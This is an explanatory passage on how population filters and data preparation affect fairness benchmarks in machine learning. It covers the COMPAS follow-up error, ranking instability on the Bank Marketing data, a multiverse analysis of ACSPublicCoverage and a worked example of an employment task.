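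Fixing the filter before training any model prevents researchers from choosing one that favors their method. Using a published filter also helps, because it wasn't designed to suit the new method. But published filters can contain mistakes, and the filter for one of the field's most popular datasets has a serious one.

### What a faulty filter did to COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica published scores and criminal records for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and researchers adopted them as a fairness benchmark. The usual label is whether the defendant was arrested for a new crime within two years.

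ProPublica collected records up to the end of March 2016, so nobody screened after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica kept anyone with two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this rule dropped the later defendants only if they had not reoffended, which wrongly left 998 reoffenders in the data.

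Removing them lowers the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The rest of the table is calculated from Barenstein's counts, with a medium or high score treated as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 6,216 |
| Base rate | 45.1% | 36.2% |
| Majority-class baseline | 54.9% | 63.8% |
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| Lift (points) | 10.4 | 2.1 |
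| Errors removed | 23% | 6% |
| Lift, Black defendants (points) | 12.4 | 5.2 |
| Lift, White defendants (points) | 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Group base-rate gap (points) | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Demographic parity gap (points) | 24.0 | 24.7 |
| Equal opportunity gap (points) | 19.7 | 20.9 |
| Equalized odds gap (points) | 21.4 | 21.4 |

Accuracy hardly changes, but four-fifths of the lift disappears. For White defendants, the score is less accurate than predicting that nobody will reoffend. Among Black defendants, the more common label changes from "reoffended" to "did not reoffend".

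Correcting the mistake barely changes the fairness gaps, so ProPublica's best-known finding, that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to have a high score, still holds. The gaps barely change because 62% of the extra reoffenders had a medium or high score, close to the 63% among reoffenders who belonged in the file. The mistake therefore had much the same effect as copying some reoffenders' records at random.

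A model trained on the faulty file would learn the inflated base rate. If the extra reoffenders have features similar to those of the other reoffenders, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to about 41% in the corrected data, and the model would flag too many people. The error also affects comparisons of interventions. Moving along the mixing line to close every gap lowers accuracy by 10.4 points on ProPublica's file but by 2.1 on the corrected one, so an intervention can beat random replacement by much less on the corrected file.

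Measures that ignore the base rate would not have exposed the problem. The ROC curves for the two files are almost identical, and balanced accuracy is about 65% in both. The problem is clear when the base rate is broken down by screening date. It is between 35% and 38% in every quarter up to March 2014, 99% in the next quarter and 100% after that.

Barenstein also checked whether the corrected figure depends on the exact cut-off date. Moving the cut-off back to January 15, 2014, to allow for time defendants spent in jail, gives a base rate of 36.3%.

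The faulty file remains in use. FairGround keeps ProPublica's original data, so its two-year COMPAS tables probably contain the error. The error may also have affected Chen and colleagues' tests, in which interventions did best on a table of criminal records with a baseline of 54.5%. If those records are ProPublica's, the error produced much of the balance between the labels.

### Model rankings on the Bank data

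Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers and then tested whether differences in data preparation matter. They used Bank Marketing, a table of sales calls by a Portuguese bank, used to predict whether the customer opened a deposit account. Nine papers had prepared it in seven ways. They differed in which of two versions of the file they used, whether they chose age, job or marital status as the protected attribute, and where they split age into two groups.

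Simson and colleagues trained the same 13 ordinary models on each of the seven versions and ranked them by performance and by fairness. They then measured the correlation between the rankings from different versions, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation was 0.75 for the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, but only 0.04 for the fairness measure. One model was the second fairest in one version and the second least fair in another.

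The paper calls this fairness measure "equalized odds difference", but the formula in its appendix compares only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap. Rankings by demographic parity were more stable, which Simson and colleagues attribute to the larger number of people used to calculate each rate.

These results are limited evidence about population filters because the seven versions differ in the file and the protected attribute, not in rules such as an age or income limit. Some of the instability comes from changing the protected attribute, since the model that treats age groups most equally may not be the one that treats married and single people most equally.

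Noise may explain more of it. The least and most fair models in a version differed by 10 points on average. If the smaller group had 100 positive cases in a test set, the margin of error for its true positive rate could be as large. Averaging over ten splits, as Simson and colleagues did, reduces this noise but can't remove it, because the splits draw on the same customers.

A researcher can separate noise from a real change in the ranking by dividing each table into two halves with no people in common and ranking the models on each half. If the two halves' rankings correlate at r₁ under one filter and r₂ under the other, and the rankings under the two filters correlate at ρ, then a standard correction estimates the correlation without noise:

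ρ′ = ρ / √(r₁r₂)

Suppose ρ is 0.3. If the halves correlate at only 0.4 under both filters, ρ′ is 0.75, so both filters give mostly the same order and the test is too noisy to show it. If the halves correlate at 0.9, ρ′ is 0.33, so the filter does change the order. The correction is imprecise when there are few models or the halves correlate weakly.

### 61,440 ways to predict public insurance

A multiverse analysis repeats a study with every combination of a set of reasonable choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) applied this method to ACSPublicCoverage, with race as the protected attribute.

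| Stage | Choices |
|---|---|
| Training data | Keep all racial groups or drop some of them; leave out race, sex, both or neither as features |
| Features | Scale numbers or not; group age and income in different ways; two codings for categories |
| Model | Logistic regression, elastic net, random forest or boosted trees |
| Split into training and test data | At random, or balanced by label, by race or by both |
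| Cut-off | 50%, or predict "no coverage" only for the 10% or 25% of people with the lowest scores |
| Evaluation | Compare all racial groups or only the majority with everyone else; keep or drop small groups; test on everyone or on one of six subsets |

The choices before evaluation give 61,440 combinations. Across these combinations, the equalized odds gap ranged from 0 to 100 points and accuracy from 41.9% to 72.2%. The lowest accuracies probably come from the cut-off that predicts coverage for 90% of people in a task where most people don't have it. Accuracy and the gap were only weakly correlated (0.19).

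There are 28 ways to evaluate each finished model. For 94.5% of the models, changing only the evaluation could move the equalized odds gap by at least 90 points. One model with a typical amount of variation had a gap of 64 points in the standard evaluation and no gap in another. Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom "fairness hacking".

Very small groups probably cause much of this spread. With several racial groups, the study uses the largest difference between any two of them. The smallest group makes up 0.01% of the data, or three people in a test set of 30,000, so one person's prediction can move its true positive rate from 0% to 100%. This would also explain why the method of splitting the data mattered most, accounting for 37.5% of the variation in the gap alone and another 31.3% in combination with the cut-off. The method should hardly matter for a large table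 unless the result depends on which few people from a tiny group end up in the test set.

Some of the evaluation choices are population filters, such as testing only on US citizens or only on people in Los Angeles. But every run kept the task's own age and income limits, so the study can't show how the results would change if the income limit were $20,000 or $40,000 instead of $30,000.

A full multiverse analysis takes a lot of computation, but a small sample of the combinations is enough to identify the most important choices. When Simson and colleagues analyzed a random 1% of the combinations, about 614 runs, the estimated importance of each choice had an average correlation of 0.996 with the full results. The ranking of the minor choices was much less accurate.

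### Rankings across 44 datasets

FairGround covers far more variety. Simson and colleagues ran seven interventions and a plain logistic regression five times each on all 136 scenarios, for 5,440 models. No intervention was consistently best. Learning Fair Representations, adversarial debiasing and a version of the reductions method tended to rank well, but their ranks varied considerably. Learning Fair Representations sometimes failed to run because its changes to the data left only one label. Many interventions changed a score by no more than one point.

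The scenarios differ in subject, size, features and protected attribute, so the unstable rankings can't be attributed to filters. Neither FairGround nor the two 2024 studies retrained the same methods on the same survey while changing only an age, income or employment limit.

### Writing the filter down

Readers often can't tell what data a paper used. In their study of data practices, Simson and colleagues checked 262 prediction experiments and found that 41 gave too little information to identify the label and 23 gave too little to identify the protected attribute. For the features, 98 gave too little information and another 34 left readers to guess. Source code was available for 39% of all 280 experiments.

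Filters on race are common and often go unexplained. Of 59 experiments that used COMPAS and described how they handled race, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept the data as it was. These experiments come from papers dated 2021 or earlier, but a smaller check of papers from 2023 found similar choices of datasets and protected attributes.

Ding and colleagues document their filters carefully, but their main text describes three of them slightly differently from the appendix, which gives the exact rules.

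| Task | Main text | Appendix | Effect of following the main text literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSMobility | Ages "between" 18 and 35 | 19 to 34 | Adds about 78,000 people, or 12% |
| ACSEmployment | Ages "between" 16 and 90 | 17 to 89 | Adds roughly 40,000 16-year-olds, few with jobs |
| ACSIncome | Income of at least $100 | Income above $100 | Adds only people who report exactly $100 |

The first two effects are estimates that assume about the same number of people at each age. The ACSMobility difference is large enough to change a base rate, especially since many 18-year-olds still live with their parents. Readers can tell which version of the filter a researcher used if the paper reports the number of rows and the base rate after each filter step.

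FairGround makes some of this routine. It treats each variant of a dataset as a separate entry, records the usual label, features and protected attributes, and computes the base rate overall and in each group. Its software downloads the data from the original source and applies the same documented steps each time, though users can change them.

These records don't guarantee a sensible population. FairGround has no separate field for the population filter, so the filter has to be described in a general description field. Its ACSEmployment table is unfiltered and includes children. By default, the software fills blanks in categorical columns with a placeholder, so a model could still detect which values were missing.

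### A worked choice for an employment task

Suppose a state agency plans to invite adults without jobs to a training program open to everyone aged 18 to 64. It will invite anyone whom a model predicts to be out of work. A researcher wants to know which of two interventions, P or Q, comes closer to giving Black and White people without jobs the same chance of an invitation.

The decision determines both the filter, which keeps everyone aged 18 to 64, and the label. "Yes" means that the person has no job, so workers on leave and members of the armed forces get the label "no". ACSEmployment would count both groups as not employed, so the researcher defines a new task in folktables.

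Before training anything, the researcher writes down the filter, the label, the 50% cut-off, the equal opportunity gap as the main measure, and one alternative filter. The alternative keeps people aged 25 to 54, which leaves out many students and early retirees who may not want training. Dropping everyone who isn't looking for work would be a poor alternative because it would remove only people with the label "yes", so the filter would depend on the outcome, as ProPublica's did.

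The researcher then counts the people in each group. These counts are invented for a state about the size of Alabama, and the margins assume that cross-validation tests each person once.

| | White, 18–64 | Black, 18–64 | White, 25–54 | Black, 25–54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 8,000 | 12,500 | 5,000 |
| Positive cases (no job) | 5,600 | 2,880 | 2,625 | 1,350 |
| Base rate | 28% | 36% | 21% | 27% |
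| Majority-class baseline | 72% | 64% | 79% | 73% |
| Margin for a true positive rate of 50% (points) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The margin of error for the equal opportunity gap is about 2.2 points with the main filter and 3.3 with the alternative. Testing on a fifth of the main table would raise the main filter's margin to 5 points, too wide to detect a small difference between interventions.

The researcher also checks the base rate at each year of age. A rate of 0% or 100% at some ages would suggest that the filter or the label is wrong. This check would have caught the children in ACSEmployment, and running it by screening date would have caught the error in COMPAS.

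Suppose the model without an intervention is 80% accurate on the main table, 10.3 points above the overall baseline of 69.7%, and has an equal opportunity gap of 9 points. P reduces the gap to 2 points and Q to 4, and each lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Both keep about 85% of the lift over the baseline but less than half of the gap, so both are well above the mixing line.

With the alternative filter, P reduces the gap from 7 points to 4, and Q reduces it to 2. Accuracy falls from 84% to 82.5% with either method, against a baseline of 77.3%. The researcher can report that both interventions narrowed the gap under both filters while keeping most of the accuracy gain over the baseline. P and Q switched order, but the differences between them are small enough to be noise, so the results don't show that either is better. Resampling the same people for both methods would give a more precise interval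 for the difference. If P were then clearly better in one table and Q in the other, the agency should give more weight to the result for ages 18 to 64, because those are the people it can invite.
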